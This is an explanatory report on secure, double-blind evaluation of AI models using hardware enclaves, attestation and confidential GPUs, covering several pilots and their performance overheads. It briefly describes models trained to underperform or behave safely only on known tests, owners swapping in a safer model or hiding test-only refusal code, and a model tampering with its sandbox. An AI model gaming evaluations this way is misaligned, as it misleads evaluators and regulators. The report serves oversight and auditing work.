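# Secure protocols for evaluating AI models: alternatives to standard trusted execution environments

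## What must a secure evaluation protect, and what does an enclave contribute?

A secure evaluation protocol lets an outside evaluator test an AI model without seeing inside it, while the model's owner learns only what both sides agreed to disclose about the test. Such a protocol usually runs the test inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, which is a hardware-isolated area of a computer whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. Enclaves slow the test somewhat and require trust in the companies that make the chips, so researchers have proposed other designs. Many of these began as general methods for running AI models privately or verifiably, and researchers have tried only some of them on evaluations.

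In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot evaluation in which each side had something to keep private. Google holds the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. The Singapore AI Safety Institute holds a private set of prompts meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. According to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), important outside tests used to require either that the evaluator hand over its prompts, so the company might see the questions in advance, or that the company hand over its weights and risk its intellectual property. The partners in the pilot instead put both the prompts and the weights into an enclave. They call this a double-blind evaluation because neither side sees what the other is protecting.

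### The four requirements

The weights have to stay secret from the evaluator. In the pilot's technical report (*Double Blind Evals*, 2026), Trask, Messing and colleagues say that owners are protecting a very large capital investment, intellectual property, and capabilities that others could use to cause harm. The team knows of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights in the clear to protect a benchmark.

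The test has to stay secret from the model's owner. If the questions end up in the training data, the score partly measures memory, a problem known as contamination. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of such leakage in roughly half of 31 models. Much of this is probably accidental. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that a developer who knows the tasks could also deliberately train the model to underperform on them, or to behave safely only on them. In a safety test, this is worse than ordinary exam cheating, because a low score on a dangerous skill makes the model look safe.

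The score has to be correct. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) give a notation that makes this exact in *TRUCE*, a system for private benchmarking. Let M be the model's architecture, w its weights, x₁ to xₜ the questions and l₁ to lₜ the expected answers. For each question, zᵢ is 1 if M(w, xᵢ) = lᵢ and 0 otherwise, and the accuracy is (z₁ + … + zₜ)/t. A score is correct if it equals this number, computed over all t questions with the grading rule both sides accepted. A correctly computed score can still rest on bad questions, and secrecy makes those harder to spot, which is why Rajore and colleagues treat the auditing of private tests as a separate problem.

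Finally, the model under test has to be the one the owner claims it is. Otherwise an owner could submit a more cautious version than the one it sells. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) calls this requirement model verifiability and meets it by publishing a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. A hash ties a published score to one model, but it does not reveal what else the owner tested. Trask and colleagues cite a frontier laboratory that tested 27 private variants of its models on a public leaderboard and published the top scorer. Revealing the other 26 would require a rule that every run goes into a public log.

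How much an evaluation keeps secret depends on the output the parties have agreed on. In the design of Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave releases a single aggregate result. In one of the Google runs, staff of AVERI, a nonprofit evaluator, graded the model's replies themselves, so they saw much more of the model's behavior than one number would have shown. Both arrangements can count as double-blind, although they leak different amounts.

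### Five arrangements of trust

Rajore and colleagues describe five ways of running a private test, grouped by who has to be trusted, and their software supports all five. They discuss the second for open models, but the table shows how it would apply to a secret model.

| Arrangement | Where the model runs | Who gains sight of the weights | Who gains sight of the test | What the parties must trust |
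|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access through an API | The owner's servers | Nobody | The owner | The owner |
| Weights handed to the evaluator | The evaluator's machines | The evaluator | Nobody | The evaluator |
| Neutral third party | The third party's machines | The third party | The third party | The third party |
| Enclave | Protected hardware on any host | Nobody, if the enclave holds | Nobody, if the enclave holds | The chip makers and the software in the enclave |
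| Secure multi-party computation | Both parties' machines together | Nobody | Nobody | The cryptography and, in the fastest systems, each party's adherence to the protocol |

An API, the interface through which customers send prompts to a model, is the easiest of these to set up, but it exposes the questions most directly because prompts reach the owner's servers in plain text. Rajore and colleagues cite a survey of published research in which 42% of the papers may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way, about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks in total. This could happen without anyone cheating, because the terms of use allowed the company to improve its models with what users typed. Even a well-meaning owner may find it hard to recognize benchmark questions in its logs and filter them out. Contracts and promises not to log anything help, and Isaac and colleagues maintain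 that such measures have long kept outside prompts confidential, but the evaluator cannot check whether the owner complies. The evaluator also cannot tell which model is answering, because it sees only the replies.

Handing the weights to the evaluator works well for open models, whose weights are already public. With a closed model, it reveals weights the owner wants to keep secret. The evaluator also computes the score alone, so the owner now has to trust the evaluator rather than the other way around. Some evaluators do get this access, usually for work that needs the model's internals, such as probing its activations. According to Trask and colleagues, they tend to have deep ties to the owner, often as its employees, which casts doubt on their independence.

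In principle, a neutral third party would satisfy everyone by taking the model's weights and the test questions, running the test without encryption and reporting the score. But it is hard to find an institution that a frontier laboratory would trust with its weights and a government would trust with its most sensitive questions, and a single breach there would expose both. An enclave is best understood as an attempt to build this third party out of hardware.

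Secure multi-party computation (MPC) needs no third party. The two sides run an interactive protocol in which each sees only random-looking messages, and at the end they learn the result. Both sides need to know the model's architecture, whereas an enclave can hide that too. MPC was also far slower than an enclave in the TRUCE measurements.

### How an enclave works

The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines a TEE as an environment that provides some level of assurance that unauthorized parties cannot view data in use, alter those data, or alter the code that processes them. Unauthorized parties include the machine's administrators and its owner.

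A secure evaluation must first protect data in memory. On an ordinary cloud server, the operator can read whatever its customers' programs hold in memory because it controls the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. An enclave prevents this. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, explains that the processor reads data from memory and decrypts it with a key specific to the running program. The program works on the decrypted data in isolation, and the processor encrypts the results before they return to memory. The chip creates the key when the enclave starts, keeps it in hardware that no software can read, and destroys it when the enclave stops.

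Private memory is of little use if the program inside it doesn't do what it is claimed to do. So while the enclave starts up, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control. The firmware hashes the operating system's kernel, the kernel hashes the application, and so on. These hashes are called the enclave's measurements.

The chip then puts the measurements into a report and signs it with a key derived from a secret that the manufacturer burned into the silicon. The manufacturer publishes certificates for its chips, so anyone can check that the signature came from a genuine chip. This process is called attestation. The report also includes a nonce, a fresh random number chosen by whoever asked for the report, which prevents the host from replaying an old one. Finally, it includes a public key that the enclave has just generated, which lets a party confirm that it is talking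 to that enclave and not just that a sound enclave exists somewhere.

The model owner and the evaluator send their secrets only after attestation. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference text on attestation, distinguishes the attester, which produces the evidence, from the verifier, which appraises it, and the relying party, which acts on the outcome. One of its standard use cases is protecting a confidential machine-learning model by releasing the model, or the key to decrypt it, only if attestation succeeds. In a double-blind evaluation, the owner and the evaluator are both relying parties. The owner compares the enclave's measurements with those it expects, uses the enclave's public key to establish a shared encryption key, and sends the weights encrypted under that key. The evaluator does the same with the test. Attestation must come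 first because, as ANSSI points out, the software image is unencrypted before it runs, and the host could read any secret stored in it.

A measurement is only a number, so someone has to connect it to software that people can read. Trask and colleagues want reproducible builds for this, so that any outsider can compile the public source code and get an identical file with the same hash. They also note that chip makers designed enclaves to protect one customer from its cloud provider, while an evaluation has to protect two customers from each other. Agreeing on the program makes this possible. If both sides have inspected software that computes a score, outputs it and deletes everything else, neither can get more than the score out of it. This argument is weaker when one side also wants to hide its code, because the other side must then approve a program it cannot fully read.

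The weights raise a similar difficulty because they arrive after startup, so the startup measurements do not cover them. In the design of Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave therefore hashes the weights, the test data and the grading code after loading them, and issues a second signed report that binds those hashes to the result. A later user can ask for proof that the model answering them has the same hash. The evaluator needs the second report to know which model it tested, because memory encryption keeps the weights secret but does not identify them.

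All of these protections depend on the hardware maker. Trask and colleagues assume that the guarantee can be broken only if the cloud provider and the manufacturer collude. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that anyone who can certify a chip's key could produce valid reports for any software without possessing the chip. In the Google pilot, the model's owner was also the cloud provider, so the assumption required much more trust from the evaluator than from Google. ANSSI advises against relying on enclaves when the provider may be hostile, given the record of successful attacks.

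### Process enclaves, confidential virtual machines and confidential GPUs

Enclaves vary considerably in size. In a process enclave (Intel's SGX is the best known), the developer splits a program in two and runs only the sensitive part in protected memory. The trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the security claim to hold, is therefore small and easier to review. But early process enclaves had little memory and no GPU support, which rules them out for most language models.

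A confidential virtual machine, such as one built with AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX, protects a whole virtual computer, including its operating system. Existing programs run unchanged, and memory is much less of a constraint. But the trusted computing base then includes the guest operating system and its firmware, and ANSSI found that cloud providers often supply part of that firmware without letting customers inspect it.

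Large models need GPUs, and a GPU has its own processors and memory outside the CPU's protection. NVIDIA introduced the first commercial confidential GPU with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that this GPU must be paired with a confidential virtual machine. The two negotiate keys, and the virtual machine encrypts its data and places it in unprotected memory. The GPU fetches the data and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory, which a hardware firewall blocks the host from accessing. The GPU also has its own burned-in identity and signs its own attestation report, which software in the virtual machine can check against NVIDIA's reference values before any work begins.

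GPU generations differ in what they encrypt, which matters for large models. An H100 does not encrypt its memory or the fast NVLink connections between GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that a group of H100s therefore has to communicate securely through the host. NVIDIA's threat model accepts unencrypted data in GPU memory because that memory sits inside the chip package, where probing it is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. The B100 generation encrypts both the memory and the NVLink connections. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the outside party then checks the virtual machine and the GPU together, and the GPU releases its session keys only after both reports pass.

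### Semi-honest and malicious parties

How much protection a design needs depends on how badly the other side might behave. Cryptographers distinguish two kinds of adversary, which the survey *SoK* (2025) defines for MPC. A semi-honest adversary follows the protocol but tries to infer secrets from the messages it sees. A malicious adversary may do anything, including departing from the protocol, tampering with messages, supplying false inputs or colluding with others.

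In an evaluation, a semi-honest model owner runs the right model on the right questions but keeps a copy of any question it can recover. A malicious owner might also substitute a safer model or alter the answers. A protocol that is secure only against semi-honest parties can therefore protect the weights and the test, but it does not guarantee the model's identity or the correct score if someone deviates from the protocol. Assuming that nobody will deviate is a large assumption when the party being examined has a financial stake in the result. It is also common, and Rajore and colleagues report that the most efficient MPC systems make it, though slower ones do not.

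Even when a protocol is secure against malicious parties, a party can follow every step correctly with the wrong weights as its input, so the protocol still needs some way to fix which weights are evaluated. Enclave designers assume that the host is malicious and controls the operating system and the hypervisor, but they don't promise availability, because the host can always switch the machine off.

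### What "alternative" means

People seek alternatives to the standard enclave either to reduce overhead, the extra time or money compared with an unprotected run, or to place less trust in hardware makers. These aims often conflict, and four families of design pursue them. Split execution keeps the sensitive steps in an enclave and passes the heavy arithmetic, in disguised form, to an ordinary GPU. This is meant to improve speed, but it still requires trust in the chip that hosts the enclave. Computation on hidden data, either by MPC or by homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on data without decrypting them, removes the need for trusted hardware but adds overhead. A zero-knowledge proof lets the owner show that a fixed set of secret weights produced a given score while revealing nothing else about them. It addresses correctness and the identity of the model, but an owner who runs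 the model in the ordinary way still sees the questions. Re-execution checks repeat a random part of the work on trusted equipment and compare the results. They add little overhead and catch cheating with some probability, but they hide nothing from whoever ran the original computation.

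## How are models evaluated inside enclaves today?

The conventional method, which each of these four families has to beat, is to run the whole evaluation inside an enclave. Only a few groups have tried this on language models and reported the results. OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes open-source software for computing on private data, organized a rehearsal with public data in 2024. In 2025, researchers at the University of Cambridge built a prototype that produces a publicly checkable score, and they published its overhead. As far as their organizers know, the Gemini runs of August 2026 were the first in which both a frontier-class model and the test were actually secret.

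### A rehearsal with public data

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial that OpenMined ran with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. The partners already assumed that the hardware was adequate, and wanted to find out whether two organizations could agree on a computation that involved both sides' private files. The trial used no real secrets. GPT-2, a small open model, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio stood in for the institute's private tests.

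Each organization ran a Datasite, a server that holds its sensitive files and controls what outsiders may do with them. The enclave was a third machine, rented from Microsoft Azure, that combined an AMD confidential virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100. PySyft, OpenMined's software, connected the three. Each Datasite provided a mock version of its secret file, with the same format but invented contents, so a researcher could write and debug the evaluation without seeing the real weights or questions.

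The researcher then submitted the finished code with policies on what could go in, what could come out and when the job could run. Staff at both organizations read the code and could check the enclave's attestation themselves before signing their approval. The Datasites sent the real files to the enclave over an encrypted channel only after both organizations had approved. The enclave ran the job, returned the result to the researcher and shut down. Both organizations could review a shared log of every action.

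With everyone on the same call, this took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the model and delivering the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%. Trask and colleagues attribute even that delay mostly to immature software rather than to the enclave itself.

The 28-minute figure probably understates the human effort because it excludes the work each organization did beforehand to get permission to take part. The team said it wanted to assess that work but published no figure for it. The files were also public, and people guarding secret weights would presumably read the code more slowly. The outside researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which was harmless with GPT-2, but a frontier developer would want to hide it.

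### A score that outsiders can check

In the 2024 trial, one researcher received the result. Schnabl and colleagues designed *Attestable Audits* for a wider audience, including people who later use the model and want to know that it is the one the auditor tested. Their design has three protocols, each of which begins with a new enclave and a fresh attestation.

The first protocol, called prepare, is optional. Some enclaves are too small for the full model, so the owner may need to quantize it, storing each weight with fewer bits. The owner sends the full model to the enclave, which makes the quantized version, hashes both and returns the quantized one encrypted. The enclave also signs a statement that the quantized model, identified by its hash, was made from the full one, and publishes it in a public record called a transparency log.

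In the audit protocol, the owner sends the model and the auditor sends the test data and grading code. The enclave runs them in a sandbox, an isolated compartment, so that malicious code from either party cannot interfere with the program around it. The enclave then publishes the aggregate result in the log, with the signed statement linking the result to the model and the test, and shuts down.

The inference protocol covers ordinary use after the audit. A new enclave downloads the earlier statements from the log and includes them in its own attestation. The owner loads the model, and the enclave shuts down if the model's hash does not match the audited one. A user then sends an encrypted prompt and gets a reply with a signed statement linking the model, the audit score, the prompt and the reply. If the reply is harmful, the user can show the statement to a regulator as evidence that the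 audit missed something.

The prepare step has a weak point, because its signed statement proves only that the quantized model came from the full one. Schnabl and colleagues want an owner to be able to deploy the full model while citing the quantized model's score, on the grounds that the quantized model approximates the full one. Whether the two behave alike has to be measured, and the result could differ from one test to the next.

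The team's prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's open 8-billion-parameter model, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves without a GPU, with the model quantized to 4 bits per weight. The team sent it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), XSum (summarization), and ToxicChat (which includes attempts to provoke toxic replies). The team then repeated the tests without an enclave, twice on CPUs and once on an NVIDIA L40S GPU, where the model kept its 16-bit weights.

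| Run | Price per hour | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 CPU cores | $0.38 | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 CPU cores | $0.19 | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 CPU cores | $0.38 | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| No enclave, GPU | $0.89 | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues report that their prototype costs 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but their own prices put the ratio at about 48. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and the GPU cost $0.12. The figure of 21.7 is $2.61, the cost on a CPU without an enclave, divided by the GPU's $0.12.

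The factor of 48 combines a 21.7-fold increase in cost from moving from the GPU to an ordinary CPU with a further 2.2-fold increase from adding the enclave ($5.80 divided by $2.61). Most of the 2.2-fold increase comes from the price of the machine. On four cores, the enclave ran only about 10% slower than the unprotected CPU, but it needed a machine that cost twice as much because it could use only half of the machine's eight cores. The result therefore mainly shows that CPUs are poorly suited to running language models. Schnabl and colleagues guess that the overhead could be as low as fivefold on a confidential GPU, but they did not measure it.

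Speed was a bigger practical problem than price. At 1.84 tokens a second, an evaluation that generated a million tokens would take a little over six days and cost $58. The GPU would finish it in less than an hour and a half for $1.20. Most institutes could afford $58, but six days is a long time to spend evaluating a model this small, and a larger one would not have fit in the enclave.

The enclave does not seem to have affected the scores. MMLU accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 52.6% across the three CPU runs, a spread that chance alone could produce with 500 questions. The GPU run scored higher, at 58.9%, but it used a different precision and context size, and some of the gap seems to come from answers in the wrong format. When Schnabl and colleagues excluded replies that their grader could not read, the enclave's accuracy rose to 57.4%. In a separate comparison outside the enclave, also restricted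 to readable answers, a 4-bit model scored 56.2% and an 8-bit one 57.5%. The toxicity rates of 2.4% and 2.6% represent only 12 and 13 replies out of 500, too few to settle much.

The prototype requires everyone to trust Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each reader can rely on whichever attestation they trust. This makes the score harder to fake but increases the risk of theft, because a flaw in any one enclave would expose both the weights and the test.

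### The double-blind runs on Gemini

The 2026 pilot moved the whole model onto a confidential GPU. Trask and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single 80 GB H100, paired with an Intel TDX confidential virtual machine. The virtual machine ran on Google Cloud in Confidential Space, Google's environment for confidential workloads.

AVERI ran its evaluation first, followed by the Singapore AI Safety Institute, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI drew its prompts from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark owned by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's institute used its own prompts.

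According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google could see neither the prompts nor the replies because only AVERI decrypted its run. This protects the test well, but it means that AVERI graded the replies outside the enclave. The attestation can provide evidence of which software produced the replies, but not that AVERI graded them correctly, and a company that hasn't seen the replies would struggle to dispute its score. Schnabl and colleagues' design runs the grading code inside the enclave so that the attestation also covers the score, but this works only for tests that a program can grade.

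Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The owner gathers the weights and the inference code, which turns a prompt into a reply. The evaluator gathers its prompts and evaluation code, and the two confirm that they want to work together.
2. One of them launches the enclave and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other privilege over it.
3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
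4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model or the test. A standard interface makes this unnecessary.
5. Each party uploads its code and its secret files. Either may black out parts of the code.
6. Each party reviews the other's code and tells the enclave whether it approves.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the evaluation and releases the result to whoever they agreed should get it.

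In 2024, the secret files left their owners only after both sides had approved the code. Here the files enter the enclave in the fifth step, and both sides approve the code in the sixth. Between those steps, the secrets depend on PySyft refusing to run anything that lacks two approvals, so the hash check in the third step has to happen before the files enter.

### Approving code that neither side will fully show

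The model owner and the evaluator each have to approve the other's code before the enclave runs it, but both programs can contain secrets. The owner's inference code reveals how the model is built, and the evaluator's code can reveal what the evaluator is looking for.

Trask and colleagues get around this by breaking the code down into basic operations. A secret architecture is a secret arrangement of ordinary operations, such as adding or multiplying arrays of numbers, that come from public libraries such as PyTorch and JAX. The owner can therefore redact the lines that reveal the arrangement, provided that those lines call only functions on an agreed allowlist. The allowlist can include a function that adds two arrays, but not one that opens a network connection or writes data somewhere it could leave the enclave. A tool called syft-restrict checks the redacted lines against the allowlist,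 and the reviewer receives an attestation of that check along with the readable part of the code. If none of the redacted lines can send data out of the enclave, the redacted code cannot leak the prompts.

The evaluator can redact its own code in the same way, but its allowlist has to be stricter. The evaluator usually receives the results, so a hidden routine could copy some of the weights into the output without using the network. Trask and colleagues say that the evaluator's list should exclude functions that leak the owner's intellectual property, but they do not explain how to identify such functions. Schnabl and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting the output. In their design, the auditor shows its code only to the regulator, and the owner relies on the sandbox and on the output being a single aggregate result, which can hold little of the weights.

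An allowlist also doesn't show that the hidden code computes the right thing. An owner could use permitted arithmetic to make the model refuse more requests during the test, and the reviewer would see only a redacted passage that had passed its check. The weights, and therefore their hash, would be unchanged. To catch this, someone would have to compare the complete inference code used in the test with the code that serves customers. The seven steps include nothing like this comparison, but the inference protocol of Schnabl and colleagues comes close, because its attestations cover the model's code as well as its weights and a user can check that the deployed model matches.

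### What the evaluators still had to take on trust

The Gemini runs did not fully follow this plan. Gemini's inference code uses Google's own versions of some operations, which are not in any public library. Replacing them with open-source versions was too much engineering work for the pilot, so AVERI could neither read some of the code nor check it against an allowlist. AVERI knew this and accepted the setup.

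AVERI also could not rebuild the operating system for itself. Google publishes the source code of Confidential Space and the hashes of a genuine copy, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build requires private signing keys, so outsiders cannot reproduce it exactly. An evaluator can confirm that the enclave is running the version Google published, but cannot independently confirm that this version was built from the public source code.

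Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report in the pilot, so the evaluators relied on the company whose model they were testing. The protocol is designed for each participant to verify the report itself, without having to trust a central service. The 2024 trial had also used outside verification services, from Microsoft and NVIDIA, but neither company owned the model.

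Trask and colleagues disclose all of these gaps and list them as future work. Each one requires the evaluator to trust Google more, but not the other way around. The pilot offers good protection against accidental contamination, but it is much less convincing against a deliberate attempt by Google to get the prompts, because Google supplied the unread code and the operating system and ran the verification service. Nobody has suggested that Google tried this, but the enclave is supposed to spare the evaluator from relying on the owner's good faith.

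Attacking the system would be one way to find out how much these gaps matter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, recommends that independent teams try to forge attestations and get around monitoring. The reports on the three trials don't mention such an exercise.

### Work since the pilots

Nobody appears to have published another double-blind test of a proprietary language model since August 2026, but related work is under way. In March the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, signed a research agreement with OpenMined on evaluations that must keep the model, data or benchmark confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the work will use PySyft and inform voluntary standards, but gives no results. In medicine,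 Trask and colleagues point to MedPerf, an MLCommons platform that tests AI models on hospital data without the data leaving the hospital. MedPerf has also evaluated encrypted medical imaging models inside Google's Confidential Space.

Other designs apply enclaves to auditing more broadly. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) uses attestation to show which code carried out an audit, and predicts that frontier AI companies will soon offer versions of their models that run in enclaves. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI said in November that it was already testing private inference, in which a customer checks an attestation before sending a prompt. This could make double-blind evaluations easier to arrange, because a company that already runs its models in enclaves for customers has done much of the engineering that an evaluator would otherwise have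 to request. Private inference alone would not let the evaluator read the company's code.

All three trials consisted of sending prompts to a model and collecting the replies. Testing a model as an agent, with tools and a computer to use, is harder inside a sealed machine. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help with cybersecurity tests of very capable models, because a model that altered its weights or its sandbox would change the enclave's hash and immediately stop the run. This seems too optimistic, because the measurements described earlier record software as it loads. A later change in memory would not alter them unless something in the enclave kept measuring.

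### Is the bottleneck people or computing?

Trask and colleagues argue that computing is no longer the main obstacle to double-blind evaluation and that legal agreements and code review now take the most effort, as the 2024 trial had already suggested. A new evaluation usually brings new code, which engineers on both sides have to read, and new hashes, which they have to check against the expected values. If one side redacts its code, the two sides also have to agree on the allowlist. Lawyers have to settle what each organization may learn and who is responsible if something leaks.

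Participants in the 2024 trial found that the process exposed them to too much technical detail, and they asked for something like the padlock a web browser shows for a secure connection. Trask and colleagues adopted this as their long-term goal in 2026. The parties could avoid repeating much of the effort by agreeing on a standard evaluation program. Prompts are data, so an evaluator could change them every month without changing the program or its hash, and reviewers would need to read the code only once.

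In January 2026, seven months before the Gemini announcement, Brundage and colleagues appeared to reach a different conclusion. They noted that PySyft and enclaves had already supported a confidential evaluation of a small language model, but said that such techniques needed to become significantly more efficient to be viable for frontier models. They did not say whether they meant computing time, staff time or both. Brundage and several others co-wrote both reports, so the two positions are probably less opposed than they seem.

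The 2024 pilot was timed on only five rows of data and a very small model. Approving the code takes about as long for five questions as for fifty thousand, but machine time grows with the number of questions and the size of the model, so its 4% share would rise in a large evaluation. The 2026 report gives no running time, and its figure of less than 5% for computing overhead comes from an NVIDIA article about the H100, not from the Gemini runs.

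For a model that fits on one GPU and a fixed list of prompts, Trask and colleagues are probably right that people are the bottleneck. The largest models are a different case. Trask and colleagues expect frontier models with trillions of parameters to need clusters of confidential machines, which they describe as the next milestone. Even at one byte per parameter, a trillion parameters fill 1,000 GB, more than twelve H100s can hold. Those GPUs would have to exchange data constantly over protected links, and the 2024 report warns that the timing of this traffic could reveal details of the model.

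## How much does an enclave slow a model down?

The slowdown depends on what the enclave is compared with. A model that moves from a GPU into a CPU-only enclave slows down for two reasons: CPUs are slower at this kind of arithmetic, and the enclave has to protect the work. Both made the *Attestable Audits* prototype more expensive, but the move to CPUs added far more than the protection did. An enclave that includes a GPU avoids the first slowdown, so designs that promise to be faster than an enclave should be judged against the slowdown from protection alone.

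### The cost of protection on a CPU

Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich measured this second overhead in *Confidential LLM Inference*. They ran Meta's open model Llama 2 on Intel servers in a process enclave (SGX) and in a confidential virtual machine (TDX), and compared both with unprotected runs on the same servers. On one of a server's two processors (a single socket), the 7-billion-parameter model lost less than 10% of its throughput, measured in tokens generated per second. Counting delay per token as well, the overhead was 4.8% to 6.2% for SGX and 5.5% to 10.7% for TDX. An ordinary virtual machine already had an overhead of 1.8% to 5.4%, which accounts for part of the TDX figure. Memory encryption accounts for much of the rest.

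On two sockets, TDX overhead rose to 12–24%, and SGX overhead reached 230%. The connection between the sockets encrypts all traffic, and neither enclave's software could reliably keep data in the memory nearest to the processor using it. Models too large for one socket's memory, such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, can't avoid this overhead.

A CPU enclave can be cheaper to run than a confidential GPU. When the 7-billion-parameter model handled one prompt at a time, Chrapek and colleagues found that a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a CPU enclave. (Intel supplied the hardware for the study.) Recent Intel processors have dedicated circuits for matrix arithmetic, and a single prompt leaves most of an expensive GPU idle. The CPU no longer had an advantage when the model handled 128 prompts at once. An evaluator with a fixed list of questions can easily send that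 many, so a GPU will usually be the better choice. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) also concludes that models with 70 billion parameters need GPU enclaves, because a CPU cannot read the weights from memory fast enough.

### Measurements on confidential GPUs

On a single H100, Chrapek and colleagues measured a throughput loss of 4% to 8%, which shrank as they processed more prompts together or made the prompts longer. For Blackwell, the next generation of NVIDIA GPUs, two studies from 2026 seem to disagree. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid) reports a loss on B200s of 1% to 3% when the software is well configured and 30% to 40% with its default settings. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang) reports losses of 13% to 27% on the newer B300.

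Both studies come from companies that sell confidential computing and benefit from low figures. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang work for Phala. Phala announced its paper in a post called *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), although the paper found losses of up to 27%. The large losses are therefore easier to believe than the small ones, but each company also has a remedy to promote, which gives it some reason to report large losses.

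Two other sources have a similar interest. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports performance losses of 1% to 7.5% for a 397-billion-parameter model on B300s. The article advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, but the average loss across its 14 settings is nearly 4%. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, tested several software packages for Tinfoil, which runs models for customers inside enclaves. They found that protection lengthened the delay between tokens by about 1% to over 100%.

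The table compares each protected run with an unprotected run of the same setup. vLLM and SGLang are serving software, which receives prompts, groups them and directs the GPU.

| Source | Hardware | Serving software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | One H100 | vLLM | 4–8% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | SGLang as shipped | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | SGLang with patches | Usually about 1% or less, 6.5% at worst |
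| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | SGLang with patches | About 3% for long replies, 14% for short ones |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | vLLM as shipped | 13–27% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | vLLM with one setting changed | About 1% for a standard model, 5% for a mixture of experts |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | SGLang with patches | 1–7.5% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s | vLLM as shipped | 30–48% |

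### Where the time goes

An enclave barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. Yin and Wang ran a chain of 96,000 matrix multiplications on a B300, a Blackwell GPU. The chain took 7,029 milliseconds without protection and 7,038 with it. They explain, as do Verma and Drean, that data in the GPU's memory stay unencrypted behind a hardware firewall. Unlike a CPU enclave, the GPU therefore doesn't have to decrypt the weights each time it reads them. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and colleagues write instead that Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory, but they had none to test.

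The delays come from traffic between the CPU and the GPU. For each token, the CPU sends the GPU hundreds of commands, such as an instruction to multiply two arrays. In confidential mode, every command travels over an encrypted channel, which adds a fixed delay however little work the command requests. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per command without protection and 15.7 with it, a difference of about 12.

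To see how this affects a model, they wrote a small program that imitates one decoding step, in which a model generates the next token for each of eight prompts. The imitation model has 36 layers with five matrix multiplications each, plus one more multiplication to produce the output, for a total of 181 commands. When the CPU sent the commands one at a time, the step took 2,644 microseconds without protection and 6,358 with it, or 2.4 times as long.

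They then recorded all the commands as a CUDA graph, a fixed sequence that the GPU can replay on a single command. The step now took 2,500 microseconds on the ordinary GPU and 2,589 on the confidential one, a difference of less than 4%. Recording the graph saved nearly 3,800 microseconds on the confidential GPU but only 144 on the ordinary one, so programmers who had only worked on ordinary GPUs would have had little reason to do it.

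Asad and Grunseid estimate the slowdown from protection as 12 microseconds multiplied by the number of commands, but this can be too low. In their own example, the formula gives about 2,200 microseconds for 181 commands, while the measured gap was 3,714, or 20.5 microseconds per command. They do call 12 a floor, and they measured 31 microseconds per command, protection included, when eight GPUs shared an enclave. Verma and Drean found an added delay of about 19 microseconds on a B300, which would account for most of the gap. Sending fewer commands still reduces the slowdown, as the formula implies.

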